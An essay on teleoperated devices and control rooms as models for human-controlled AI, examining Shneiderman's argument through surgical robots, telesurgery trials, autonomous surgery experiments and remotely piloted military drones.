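# Teleoperated robots and control rooms as models for human-controlled AI

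## The argument for teleoperated devices and control rooms as models

In teleoperation, a person operates a machine from a distance with feedback from its sensors. A surgeon at a console steers instruments inside a patient a few meters away. US Air Force crews in Nevada fly aircraft over other continents, and engineers in California direct rovers on Mars. A control room applies the idea on a larger scale, with staff in one place monitoring and directing many machines or a single complex operation such as a spaceflight.

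Teleoperated devices and control rooms entered the debate over AI largely through Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland and founding director of its Human-Computer Interaction Lab. Shneiderman cites them as proof that a machine can be highly automated and still under human control, and advises AI designers to follow their example. Whether they support that advice depends on what people do in each system, which varies considerably.

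### Teleoperation and supervisory control

The field grew out of nuclear research. In the 1940s and 1950s Raymond Goertz built devices that let workers handle radioactive material from behind a shielded wall. Operators controlled the motors of the first devices with an array of on-off switches, which was slow and gave them no sense of touch. According to *Telerobotics* (Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues, 2016), Goertz then joined pairs of arms with gears and cables, so that the far arm copied the near one and the operator could feel the forces acting on the far arm. The MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan writes in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that electrical links later replaced the cables and closed-circuit television replaced the window, so the operator could sit any distance away.

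Distance introduced a delay between giving a command and seeing its effect, which engineers call the round-trip delay. An operator working with this delay has to move a little, stop, look, and move again. By 1965, laboratory experiments had shown how badly it disrupts remote handling.

Sheridan and William Ferrell proposed a way around the problem in IEEE Spectrum (1967). Under what they called supervisory control, a person sets goals and limits, a computer carries out the detailed actions, and the person monitors and can intervene. Their design has three feedback loops. In the remote loop, a computer at the far site reads the machine's sensors and corrects its movements until it reaches a short-range goal. In the supervisory loop, the operator occasionally sets the next goal, adjusts the machine or, if necessary, guides the arm directly. The local loop runs entirely at the operator's site,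 where a computer simulates the distant machine so that the operator can preview a command's result without waiting for the signal to return.

Ferrell and Sheridan calculated how much a human operator could reduce a machine's search for a plan. In their example, a pair of jaws, either open or closed, must move block A to a new place while avoiding a wall and a second block, B. If the jaws and both blocks can each occupy ten positions along each of two axes, there are (2 × 10 × 10) × (10 × 10) × (10 × 10), or two million, possible states for a computer to search for the best sequence of moves. If the operator supplies a subgoal by ordering the machine to move B out of the way before moving A, each search involves only the jaws and one block, or 20,000 states. This reduction would make little difference to a modern computer, so part of the 1967 case for a human planner rested on a computing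 limit that has since disappeared.

An early experiment in the same laboratory hinted at the drawbacks of supervision. S. G. McCandlish simulated a remote arm and asked practiced operators to move a block from one hole to another with as few commands as possible. They could hand parts of the job, such as centering the block over the hole, to automatic routines. The routines eventually reduced the number of commands, but not at first, because operators used the help to make the task easier for themselves and performed worse on the part they still did by hand. According to IEEE Spectrum, when a routine was unreliable, operators kept calling up the display to check that the system was still working.

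Supervisory control is at one end of a range, and direct control is at the other. Under direct control, each movement of the machine follows a movement or command from the operator. Niemeyer and colleagues place shared control between the two. Under shared control, the machine modifies or adds to the operator's commands. For example, researchers have proposed a surgical robot that tracks a beating heart and moves its instruments with it, so that the surgeon can work as if the heart were still. Many real systems mix all three kinds of control.

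### The ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, ranked the possible divisions of labor between person and computer. Their scale has ten levels:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
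| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a limited time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer selects to do so |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

The list became a standard reference, and the car industry's six levels of self-driving, from no automation to full autonomy, follow the same pattern. Sheridan later said he was surprised by how seriously people had taken the list. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined it by dividing a task into four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can then rank high at one stage and low at another.

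### Shneiderman's two dimensions

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that any such scale treats more automation as less human control, so designers who think in those terms never look for ways to increase both. Shneiderman had once taught the same view. The slides of Shneiderman (2021), in *Human-Centered AI*, trace the change through editions of the textbook *Designing the User Interface*, from balancing automation against human control in 1986 to ensuring human control while increasing automation in 2016.

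The 2020 paper replaces the line with a chart of four quadrants, with automation on one axis and human control on the other. A mousetrap has little of either. An airbag has high automation and low human control, since it fires before anyone could decide anything. Playing the piano has low automation and high human control, because people want to do the work themselves. A phone camera has high levels of both, the combination Shneiderman recommends for complex and poorly understood tasks. It sets the focus and exposure and compensates for a shaking hand, while the user frames the picture, chooses the moment and can touch the screen to focus elsewhere.

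Shneiderman also illustrates all four quadrants with a single product, the pump that gives pain medication to hospital patients. A plain morphine drip delivers a fixed amount. An automated version chooses doses based on the time of day and body sensors, although no sensor measures how much pain the patient feels. A third design gives the patient a trigger, with a lockout of typically six to ten minutes between doses to prevent an overdose. The recommended design keeps the trigger, adds sensors and machine learning to adjust the dose to the patient and the disease, and connects the pump to a hospital control center where staff monitor hundreds of pumps. High human control in this example therefore involves both the patient, who asks for relief, and remote staff, who look for failures.

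The chart has danger zones at its edges, one for excessive automation and the other for excessive human control. The example of excessive automation is MCAS, the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX. It relied on a single sensor, and its designers were so sure of it that they left it out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it. Excessive human control lets people make fatal mistakes that a simple safeguard would stop, like taking a curve too fast when driving a train. Shneiderman's example of a safeguard is Positive Train Control, a system that limits a train's speed in such places.

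Neither axis of the chart has a unit. Shneiderman lists objective measures of control and autonomy among the things research still has to provide, and until it does, people can only place systems on the chart by judgment.

### The argument from the cases

The book that followed, *Human-Centered AI*, calls human-controlled devices of this kind "tele-bots." In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from the book, Shneiderman calls the da Vinci surgical robot "a well-designed tele-bot" and quotes its manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical: "Robots don't perform surgery." He describes the Mars rovers, whose various systems are controlled by dozens of operators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, as "advanced automation with an excellent integration of human tele-operation." He writes that Neil Armstrong was in charge of the Moon landing despite the automation aboard, and that "the Lunar Module was not his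 partner." He also counts drones as tele-bots, although they can hover, circle, follow waypoints or return to their take-off point without further commands, and says their pilots "are responsible for what they do." Shneiderman's 2021 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, also titled *Human-Centered AI*, extends the argument to control rooms. It calls transportation management centers, patient-monitoring displays and the Mars rovers' control rooms "compelling prototypes for still more advanced applications."

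Set out as premises, the argument is this:

1. Surgical robots, drones, rovers and the systems that people run from control rooms are highly automated.
2. People control them, and people answer for the results.
3. They are reliable and in wide use.
4. Designers should therefore build AI like them, as a powerful device under human control and not as a teammate.

The conclusion depends on two further assumptions, that human control helped make these systems reliable and that the work people want from AI is similar enough to the work of these machines for the same arrangement to succeed.

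Shneiderman allows exceptions to the conclusion. Airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers and some defensive weapons must act so fast that "there is no time for human intervention or control." Shneiderman accepts computer control of these devices if they are very carefully designed, extensively tested and continually monitored in use. Proven designs for well-understood tasks may also need less supervision over time. For cars, Shneiderman expected improved safety features to reduce the driver's role gradually, with supervisory control passing to regional centers like those for air traffic control. These centers would manage the flow of thousands of cars, track near misses and adjust speeds to the weather. Driverless taxis now allow a comparison with this forecast.

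### Objections and replies

Shneiderman says that many real designs are flawed and that he chose examples that work to show what is possible. One success is enough to show that, but a general recommendation also has to account for human-controlled systems that failed and autonomous ones that succeeded. The disasters he describes mostly involve autonomous systems, such as the Patriot missile system that shot down two friendly aircraft in the Iraq War and the trading algorithms behind stock market flash crashes. The elevator, one of his successes, replaced a human operator, and its passengers control little beyond the choice of floor. A defender of the argument can answer that surgery, war and Mars are difficult settings, and that the cases can be inspected, including their failures. Military drones, for instance, crashed often in their early years.

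The selection also makes it hard to tell what caused the good results. Shneiderman attributes reliability to engineering practices such as audit trails, safety to management that reviews failures and near misses, and trust to independent oversight by regulators, insurers and auditors. Aviation and medicine have all of these. Licensing and accident investigation might contribute as much to the record of a surgical robot or an air traffic system as the operator's controls do. This does little to weaken Shneiderman's argument, since the 2020 paper recommends the institutions together with the interface. But someone who copies only the interface can't assume they will get the same results.

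A deeper difficulty is that "control" means something different in each case. The da Vinci's instruments follow the surgeon's hands. Niemeyer and colleagues describe a rover planner as setting the goal of a movement, which the rover then reaches using its own sensors. Air traffic controllers mostly direct pilots, and mission control also works through a crew when one is aboard. In terms of the four-stage model from 2000, the surgeon in robotic surgery makes the choices and the machine refines their execution. A high score on both axes may therefore only reflect that the person has one stage and the machine another, and the old trade-off could still hold within each stage.

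Defenders of these models could reply that designers find good divisions of labor only if they stop thinking of automation as a loss of control, and that a surgeon who can cut more precisely has gained something real. This is persuasive as design advice but weaker as a refutation of the single scale, on which more automation means less human control, because it leaves open how much a person controls at the stage where the machine is strongest. That question matters most for a machine that plans and chooses as well as executes.

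Time pressure also makes it harder to treat the two dimensions as independent. By exempting airbags, Shneiderman concedes that they are not independent when a decision has to be made within milliseconds, and there is no sharp line between an airbag and a rover, whose operators have hours to plan. The ten levels show how people can lose control between these extremes. At level 6, a person has a limited time to veto an action. If that time becomes shorter than the person needs to understand the situation, level 6 becomes level 7 in practice, and the person only learns what the machine has done. Sheridan notes that supervisory control helps even without a transmission delay, because a remote arm may have to react faster than its operator can to avoid a collision or keep hold of an object.

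One reply is that people can exercise control in advance, by setting limits, testing the device and deciding where to use it, and afterwards, by studying its record. This is real control, and it is what Shneiderman asks for with the airbag. But it differs from the control a surgeon or pilot has, and the reliability of a da Vinci surgical robot is poor evidence that it works. Shneiderman also leaves open two problems that affect slower systems. People lose skills they may need when automation fails, and they struggle to stay alert when they seldom have to act. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described such effects in 1983 as "ironies of automation".

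### Tools, teammates and convergence

Some critics of machine autonomy reject Shneiderman's remedy. The psychologist Gary Klein and the researchers Jeffrey Bradshaw and Matthew Johnson point out that a machine that acts on its own for stretches of time shares a task with people, so the machine and the people depend on each other. A person has to be able to see what the machine is doing, predict what it will do next and redirect it, and the machine needs some representation of what the person intends. Members of a good human team constantly do this for one another. Klein and colleagues listed ten challenges for making automation a team player, including making machines predictable, controllable and able to negotiate about goals. They offered the list partly as a warning of how technology can disrupt coordination, and did not assume that engineers had met these challenges. On this view, a rover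 or drone with good manual controls but no coordination skills will fail its operators when the situation changes.

Shneiderman answers, "Computers are not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners." The reasons are that a machine cannot bear legal or moral responsibility, and that designers who imitate people neglect what computers do better. Shneiderman cites a rescue robot designed to describe its video to the operator in text messages, when showing the video would have conveyed more, and faster. Still, Shneiderman's requirements that designs be comprehensible, predictable and controllable are close to Johnson and Klein's. Supervisory control itself began as an analogy with a manager and a human subordinate. The two sides still disagree about whether a machine should ever take the initiative or negotiate over goals, and whether the word "teammate" leads people to trust machines too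 much. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, proposes treating AI as "tool + collaborator," with humans keeping leadership and final authority.

David Mindell, a historian of technology and an engineer at MIT, argues in *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015) that crewed, remotely operated and autonomous vehicles have grown more alike. He draws on the history of deep-sea exploration, aviation, war and spaceflight to question the usual ranking, which puts crewed vehicles at the bottom and autonomous ones at the top. Computers took over much of the work inside crewed vehicles, while engineers gave autonomous vehicles links to human operators, who wanted to know what the vehicles had found and to change the vehicles' plans. An autonomous vehicle also carries out human decisions, which its programmers made earlier and elsewhere. This history supports Shneiderman's claim that automation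 and human control can increase together. It is less informative about systems that learn their behavior from data, because their programmers did not make each decision in advance.

### Four questions for every case

If "control" covers such different arrangements, a comparison has to break it into parts. The main questions are who decides what, how fast, for how many machines, and what happens when the human or the communication link fails.

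The first requires more than one level of automation. A system may gather data automatically, let a person choose the action, and then carry it out on its own. This division may change in an emergency. It also matters whether the operator directs the machine personally or through another person.

Speed depends on the task and the round-trip delay, and the delay can also determine which kind of control is possible. Niemeyer and colleagues compare two German robots in orbit. ROTEX, which flew on the Space Shuttle in 1993, had a delay of six to seven seconds, too long for operators to feel the forces on the arm. They used predictive displays and left fine corrections to the robot's own sensors. ROKVISS, mounted on the International Space Station from 2004, had a direct radio link with a delay of about 20 milliseconds, so its operators on the ground could feel what the arm touched.

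*Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020) describes six stages in the development of remote robots, from a person working hands-on to one person supervising several machines. Shneiderman's model cases differ widely in fan-out, the number of machines one operator can handle at once. A Mars rover occupies dozens of people, whereas each regional traffic center in the 2020 forecast would look after thousands of cars. We can infer little about the traffic centers from evidence that the rover arrangement works, and the cost of the rover arrangement gives companies a reason to prefer the other.

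The last question is what the machine or a second person does as a fallback when the operator makes a mistake, stops paying attention or loses contact. A drone can fly back to its take-off point, but a surgical robot in the middle of an operation has no such simple retreat, so someone has to be standing beside the patient. Ferrell and Sheridan saw in 1967 that a capable remote machine needs little communication while all goes well but may need a great deal when something breaks. The demand on the operator and the link can therefore be greatest when either is most likely to fail.

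## Surgical robots controlled from a console

The da Vinci surgical robot gives its operator more direct control than any other machine Shneiderman recommends as a model. The surgeon decides where to cut and makes each cut. The US Food and Drug Administration writes in *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*, its web guide for patients and doctors, that such a device is "not actually a robot" because it cannot operate without direct human control.

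### From the hand to the instrument

The surgical team makes several small incisions, puts a tube through each one and connects the robot's arms to the tubes. The surgeon then sits at the console, looks into a 3D viewer and puts the thumb and middle finger of each hand into a controller. According to UCSF's training guide *Intro to Robotic Surgery Simulation*, the controllers work only while the surgeon's head is inside the viewer. The console beeps three times when it detects the surgeon's head.

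A computer converts the surgeon's hand movements into signals to the instruments. According to *Robotic invasion of operation theatre and associated anaesthetic issues*, a 2011 review, it filters out any tremor faster than six cycles per second and scales movements down by as much as 5 to 1. At that setting, moving the hand five centimeters moves the instrument one centimeter.

In the da Vinci Si, an earlier model, turning discs in the instrument's housing move cables that run down the shaft and bend a small jointed wrist at the tip, according to its manual (Intuitive Surgical, 2014). The whole arm pivots around a fixed point, which the staff position inside the patient's body wall so that the moving instrument pulls as little as possible on the incision.

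The surgeon sees the result through two cameras in a single rod, one for each eye, and uses the picture to guide the next movement. For most of the da Vinci's history, the picture was the only feedback, so surgeons had to judge by eye how hard they were pulling on tissue. With the da Vinci 5, Intuitive introduced optional instruments that measure force and let the surgeon feel it. But more feedback is not always safer. An FDA summary reposted by Innolitics warns against using the force-feedback needle driver in hysterectomy (removal of the uterus) because of a risk of bleeding that could send the patient back to the hospital.

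The surgeon controls other functions with foot pedals. One pedal disconnects the controllers so that the surgeon can move both hands somewhere more comfortable while the instruments stay still, much as a computer user lifts a mouse to reposition it. Others move the camera, switch between two instruments on the same side, or send current through an instrument to cut tissue or seal a vessel.

### Interlocks and the staff at the bedside

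The Si manual calls it "following" when the instruments copy the surgeon's hands, and several interlocks prevent or interrupt it. The surgeon cannot start following until the camera calibration is complete. When an assistant at the bedside presses the clutch button on an instrument arm to move it by hand, the console loses control of that arm. Pressing the clutch on the camera arm locks the console out of every arm, so the surgeon cannot operate while someone else is moving the camera. With certain instruments, if an outside force acts on the arm for more than 300 milliseconds, the system stops following on that arm and beeps until the force is gone.

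The assistant does much that the surgeon cannot do from the console. Intuitive Surgical makes the assistant responsible for inserting and removing the camera. It also tells staff to make sure the assistant can see all the arms and can warn the surgeon when one is about to touch the patient. To change an instrument, the surgeon brings its tip into view, frees it from any tissue, straightens the wrist and tells the assistant which arm to empty. The assistant squeezes two levers and pulls the instrument out. The robot automates part of inserting the replacement by guiding it to a point just short of where the old tip was. Any error or press of a clutch button turns this guidance off.

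The fallback is also manual. If the power fails while an instrument is gripping tissue, the assistant opens its jaws by giving a small hand tool about a quarter turn. After an unrecoverable fault, Intuitive Surgical instructs staff to remove all instruments before restarting the system.

One robot therefore occupies a surgeon, an assistant and the rest of an operating team, so its fan-out is below one. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* (Keenan, Kavanagh et al., 2026) reports that the surgeon's separation from the bedside also makes it harder to communicate, exchange instruments and respond together in an emergency. The surgeon may also be slower to recognize bleeding or a perforated organ.

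### How much surgical robots decide

Most surgical robots, like the da Vinci, work under the surgeon's continuous control. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) covers 49 robots that the FDA cleared, either for the first time or with new functions, between 2015 and 2023. It grades them from level 1, at which the robot assists under the surgeon's continuous control, to level 5, full autonomy, and places 42 of the 49 at level 1.

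Four robots reached level 2, meaning they carry out a particular task automatically. One of them, the AquaBeam, removes prostate tissue with a jet of water once the treatment map is complete. Three reached level 3, meaning they also draw up a plan for the individual patient. The TSolution One plans a knee or hip operation and mills the bone while the surgeon watches. Of the other two, one takes prostate biopsies and the other harvests hair follicles for transplants. Lee and colleagues found no robots at levels 4 or 5, and the surgeon still had to review the actions proposed by the level 2 and 3 robots.

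*Surgery 4.0*, an August 2026 review, grades the same kind of machine differently. It places robotic bone milling at level 4, together with laser eye surgery, in which the surgeon sets the parameters and positions the eye before the laser makes the cuts in a programmed sequence. These machines are examples of supervisory control, and they show that surgical robots don't always need a hand guiding each movement. They work where the surgeon can settle the plan before the cutting starts. Bone is rigid, and the team can hold an eye still, but soft organs shift, stretch and bleed during an operation, so a plan made beforehand soon goes out of date.

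FDA clearance is weak evidence that a robot improves outcomes. Makers brought 44 of the 49 robots to market through the 510(k) process, which requires them to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Lee and colleagues found clinical testing data for only 19 robots, including all three at level 3 but 13 of the 42 at level 1.

### Reported malfunctions, injuries and deaths

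The largest study of what goes wrong, *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), draws on a public FDA database of suspected device problems. Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues wrote software to find the relevant reports among 2.9 million records and interpret their free-text descriptions, then checked the results by hand. They found 10,624 events from 2000 to 2013, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. US surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations in the same period. From 2007 on, the rate of reported injuries and deaths stayed close to 83 per 100,000 operations.

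Five kinds of malfunction harmed patients or interrupted surgery. The categories overlap, because a single report can describe more than one problem.

| Malfunction | Reports | Classed as injury | Classed as death | Team switched to surgery without the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 | 38 |
| Electrical arcing or damaged tip covers | 1,111 | 193 | 0 | 18 |
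| Instrument moved, stopped or switched on or off unintentionally | 1,078 | 52 | 2 | 93 |
| System errors | 536 | 23 | 1 | 330 |
| Loss or blurring of video | 275 | 18 | 0 | 145 |

System errors often ended the robotic part of an operation, but the reports seldom included an injury. The robot's safety checks raise these errors, so many of them were interlocks working as intended. Arcing was more dangerous. It can burn tissue without triggering any interlock, and about one in six arcing reports involved an injury. The unintended movements are the most relevant to Shneiderman's argument, because in those cases the surgeon had no control of the instrument. They were rare compared with the number of operations.

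The rate of 83 per 100,000 is a lower bound. Hospitals and manufacturers fail to report some events, and human errors are less likely to be reported than device faults. Alemzadeh and colleagues also used the highest available estimates of the number of operations, which lowers the rate further. Hospitals that published their own figures had malfunctions in an average of 3% of robotic operations, about six times the rate in the FDA reports. The lowest complication rate in earlier studies of robotic surgery was 2%, more than twenty times the reported rate of injury and death.

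No one can use the FDA's device reports to compare robotic with ordinary surgery. If a patient bleeds to death after a robotic operation, the death may be reported because a device was involved, but the same death after an operation with a scalpel usually doesn't lead to a device report. A report also doesn't establish that the device was at fault, and the FDA cautions that some reports are duplicates or contain unverified information.

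Even the steady rate is hard to interpret. The number of operations per year grew tenfold between 2006 and 2013, which brought in many new surgeons. The effects of safer machines and less experienced surgeons could have canceled each other out, or neither the machines' safety nor the surgeons' experience may have changed much.

Alemzadeh and colleagues also examined the causes given in the injury and death reports from before 2013. Of 86 deaths, the reports attributed 43 to the inherent risks of surgery, 10 to the patient's history and 6 to mistakes by the surgeon or staff. They gave little or no explanation for the other 27. Of 410 injuries, 254 involved a device malfunction and only 29 a mistake by the team. By contrast, in the US malpractice cases that Keenan and colleagues reviewed, the most common allegation was negligent surgery, and most claims concerned human error rather than faulty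 equipment. Both sources are selective. Manufacturers and distributors, who must report device faults, filed about 98% of the FDA reports, while a patient's lawyer has good reason to look for negligence.

The division between human and machine error is often artificial. In one heart or chest operation, a failed electronic component caused an error from which the robot could not recover. The surgeon chose to operate the camera by hand instead of abandoning the robot. The operation ran very long and the patient was injured. Alemzadeh and colleagues list the component failure, the surgeon's decision and inadequate training for such faults among the contributing causes.

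### Comparisons with other ways of operating

Finding out whether robots make surgery safer requires studies that compare similar patients. The main alternatives to robotic surgery are open surgery and laparoscopy, in which the surgeon works through small incisions with hand-held instruments and a camera. For prostate removal, Keenan and colleagues report complication rates around the time of surgery of 7.8% with a robot, 11.1% with laparoscopy and 17.9% with open surgery. Healthier patients or more skilled surgeons could explain part of that difference.

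A randomized trial in Brisbane, Australia, ruled out the first of these explanations. John Yaxley and colleagues (2016) assigned 326 men to robotic or open prostate removal and found no significant difference in urinary or sexual function 12 weeks later. One surgeon performed the robotic operations and another the open ones, so the trial compared the surgeons as well as the methods.

The clearest warning came from the 2018 LACC trial, which compared open with minimally invasive radical hysterectomy (removal of the uterus and the tissue around it) for cervical cancer. After four and a half years, 96.5% of the open-surgery group were alive and free of disease, against 86% of the minimally invasive group. Only about one in six of the minimally invasive operations used a robot and the rest were ordinary laparoscopy, so the harm seems to come from the technique that the two share. The FDA notes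 that other studies found no difference in long-term survival, and that it cleared these robots on the basis of 30 days of follow-up, which is too short to show whether a cancer will return.

Gallbladder removal raises a different concern, because laparoscopy was already safe and routine. Kalata and colleagues (2023) compared robotic with laparoscopic operations in about a million older Americans insured by Medicare. Bile duct injuries that needed surgical repair were uncommon in both groups but about three times as frequent with the robot (0.7% against 0.2%). The patients were not randomized, and the robot's share of these operations rose from almost nothing to about 5% during the study, so inexperience may explain some of the gap. Every hospital that adopts a robot goes through a similar period, so its early patients would still face the added risk.

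Experience has a large effect on robotic surgery. Keenan and colleagues cite estimates that a surgeon needs 150 to 250 robotic prostate operations to become proficient. Injuries to major blood vessels occur in 1 to 2% of these operations and are concentrated in a surgeon's first 50. The type of surgery matters too. In the FDA reports, the death rate per operation was about nine times as high in heart, chest, head and neck surgery as in gynecology, urology and general surgery. Alemzadeh and colleagues suggest this was because the operations were harder and surgeons in those fields used robots less often.

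This record supports a modest version of Shneiderman's claim. Surgeons can use a da Vinci safely, and for some operations patients do at least as well as with other methods. But direct control does not protect a patient from a poor choice of technique or a surgeon who is still learning.

### Operating from another city

Since the da Vinci's controllers and arms communicate electronically, a surgeon could in principle sit much farther away. The French surgeon Jacques Marescaux demonstrated this in September 2001, when he sat at a console in New York and removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg. He used the ZEUS, an early competitor of the da Vinci, and the delay averaged about 155 milliseconds. Few surgeons followed his example. *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) suggests this was because the robots were too limited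 and the telecommunications too unstable.

Their study, published in the BMJ, was the first randomized trial of remote surgery. They assigned 72 patients at five Chinese hospitals to a surgeon in the same hospital or to one in another city, 1,000 to 2,800 kilometers away. The patients had prostate cancer or a kidney tumor, and every surgeon had performed more than 500 robotic operations. Dedicated lines carried the control signals and video, with an average round-trip network delay of 20 to 48 milliseconds, depending on the route. A second console stood in the operating room so that a local surgeon could take over.

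An operation counted as a success if it followed the planned steps, caused no obvious injury to a large vessel or neighboring organ, and didn't require a postponement because of a malfunction or a change of method. Handing over to the local surgeon would have counted as a failure. All 32 remote operations that took place succeeded. The one failure was in the local group, where equipment crushed a cable before the patient went under anesthesia, delaying the surgery by three days.

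The trial tested whether remote surgery lowered the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. The estimated chance of success was 2 points higher with remote surgery, with a 95% credible interval from 3 points lower to 15 points higher. Remote surgery was therefore "non-inferior" by the trial's standard. The investigators and engineers chose the 10-point margin themselves because there was no earlier trial to guide them. That margin would have allowed up to one additional failure in every ten operations.

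A trial of this size can show that the equipment works reliably in expert hands, but it is too small to measure how often rare disasters happen. If the true failure rate were 9%, a run of 32 successes would happen about one time in twenty. At the rate in the FDA reports, a surgeon would expect one injury or death in about 1,200 operations. The surgical team judged success by criteria set in advance, but it knew which patients were in which group. The robot's manufacturer also employed some of the authors. Nine of the 72 patients withdrew, and most of them chose a da Vinci instead. Wang and colleagues attribute the withdrawals to a lack of confidence in Chinese-made robots and in remote surgery.

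Moreover, the trial tested a remote surgeon with a local one in reserve. *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system* (Artifon, Kfouri and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of five remote operations in São Paulo. Near the end of one, a prostate operation, a cable at the patient's side came loose. The network was working perfectly, but the surgeon at the console, about five kilometers away, could no longer command the robot. The surgeon at the bedside took over and finished the last ten minutes without complications.

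This fallback worked, but it limits what remote surgery can offer. Its advocates want to bring expert surgeons to places that have none. If a hospital must have someone on hand who can complete any operation begun remotely, its patients may gain a more experienced surgeon, but the hospital still needs a surgeon of its own.

### How much delay a surgeon can tolerate

Surgeons need a connection with much less delay than most other teleoperators do, because they guide the instruments by video and tissue can tear in an instant. *Telesurgery in prostate cancer* (Aksakal, Soputro and colleagues, 2026) reports that surgeons generally keep functional control when the delay stays below 200 milliseconds. Longer delays can disrupt hand coordination and visual feedback. In experiments on pigs, delays approaching 900 milliseconds made the instruments lag and gave the surgeon a poor view.

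Many published delay figures cover only the network, so they can understate how long the surgeon waits. Tai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and reliability of telesurgery in China*, measured each part of the delay in 18 remote operations. On average, the network took 38 milliseconds, encoding and decoding the video took 20, and displaying it took 21. If these delays simply add up, the surgeon waited about 80 milliseconds, twice the network figure. That is still well under 200 milliseconds, and the delays in the BMJ trial probably were too.

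Distance matters less than the quality of the connection. The review by Aksakal and colleagues includes a focused-ultrasound treatment between Cleveland and Abu Dhabi, more than 11,000 kilometers apart, with an average delay of 115 milliseconds. A prostate operation over 52 kilometers in China, on a wireless 5G network, had an average delay of 140 milliseconds and a peak of 464. The surgeon completed it without complications, and Aksakal and colleagues infer that the average delay may matter more than brief peaks. But a half-second pause that is harmless while the instruments are idle might not be harmless during a cut beside an artery. The review also covers only seven patients, all from case reports or small case series, and hospitals are more likely to publish a first success than a first failure.

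### Experiments with autonomous surgery

In remote surgery, a surgeon still operates the controls, but from a distant location. Other researchers are trying to build robots that can operate without a surgeon at the controls. In July 2025, a team at Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot had carried out a central part of gallbladder removal by itself, on organs taken from dead pigs. The robot was a research version of the da Vinci, and its software, called SRT-H, had learned from recordings of people doing the same work.

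SRT-H has two layers. The upper layer uses the camera images to generate the next instruction in ordinary language, such as to place a clip on a duct. The lower layer turns that instruction and the images into instrument movements. When a movement goes wrong, the upper layer can issue a correction, such as to move an arm slightly to the left, and the lower layer makes another attempt. On all eight gallbladders tested, the robot completed the 17 tasks of clipping and cutting the duct and artery that connect the gallbladder to the rest of the body. It did so without human help, though more slowly than an expert surgeon.

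This goes well beyond bone milling, since no one gave the robot a fixed path and each organ had a different shape. It is still far from operating on a patient, because the organs did not bleed or move with breathing, and the robot did not have to open the abdomen or separate the gallbladder from the liver. Eight successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 30%. An earlier robot, STAR, also developed with Johns Hopkins researchers, had stitched together the ends of pig intestines. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a January 2026 review, tests on patients had not yet followed, at least in chest surgery.

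One obstacle is a lack of data. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) reports that surgical AI models typically learn from only dozens of cases, and that hospitals record little of an operation beyond the camera view. Another obstacle is that it is unclear who is liable for a decision that a model made and a surgeon approved. Neither obstacle looks permanent. The da Vinci's computer could record the surgeon's movements together with the video in every operation, and SRT-H learned from this kind of data. The 2026 article predicts that robots will act with more autonomy and that surgeons will move toward supervision, coordination and high-level decisions.

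Direct control is therefore still the norm for soft tissue, but it may be temporary. If surgeons do become supervisors, the da Vinci's safety record will be of little use in judging the new arrangement. The surgeons in the BMJ trial had each performed more than 500 robotic operations. Surgeons who mostly watch would take far longer to gain that experience, but they would still need it to take over when the robot could not finish an operation.

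## Remotely piloted military aircraft

The pilot of a Reaper drone supervises an autopilot for most of a flight. Takeoffs and landings have traditionally required direct control. Several well-documented crashes happened while control was passing between the pilot and the automation, or from one console to another.

The MQ-9 Reaper is an armed surveillance aircraft with a 20-meter wingspan. It succeeded the smaller MQ-1 Predator, which the US Air Force retired in 2018. General Atomics built both and originally called the Reaper the Predator B.

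### The crew and its link to the aircraft

A Reaper's two crew members sit side by side in a ground control station. The pilot flies the aircraft and fires its weapons, and the sensor operator aims the cameras and the laser that guides missiles. The pilot normally gives the autopilot a heading, altitude and speed to hold. The sensor operator also checks the pilot's work. For instance, when an aircraft has to abandon a landing and climb away, the sensor operator must confirm that the pilot's controls are set for a climb, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on a 2023 crash in Japan.

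A crew in Nevada sends commands to an aircraft over another continent through cables and a satellite. The satellite orbits about 36,000 kilometers above the equator, so a command travels at least 72,000 kilometers up and down, and the video showing its effect travels just as far back. The round trip takes nearly half a second at the speed of light. Compressing the video and moving it through ground networks adds to the delay, and crews commonly work with a round-trip delay of one to two seconds.

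That delay is at least five times the 200 milliseconds that surgeons can generally tolerate. It matters little when the pilot is telling an autopilot to turn. But near the ground, a pilot who corrects for a gust is reacting to a position the aircraft has already left, and may still be correcting after the gust has passed. The Air Force therefore stationed separate launch-and-recovery crews close to the runway to fly the aircraft by direct radio, with almost no delay. With one Reaper that crashed in September 2023, a crew in Africa launched the aircraft and a crew in Ohio flew its mission, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report*. On the flight to Japan, the distant crew handed over the aircraft about 16 minutes before landing.

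Automatic takeoff and landing removes much of the need for a local pilot, because the aircraft's computer makes the quick corrections. The Army's version of the Predator, the Gray Eagle, had this capability from the start. The Air Force added it to the Reaper later, and since the early 2020s its crews have also practiced launching and landing from far away by satellite. The crew still has to monitor the computer and take over if necessary. In Japan the pilot had planned an automatic landing, but the aircraft was too high on its approach, so the pilot landed it by hand.

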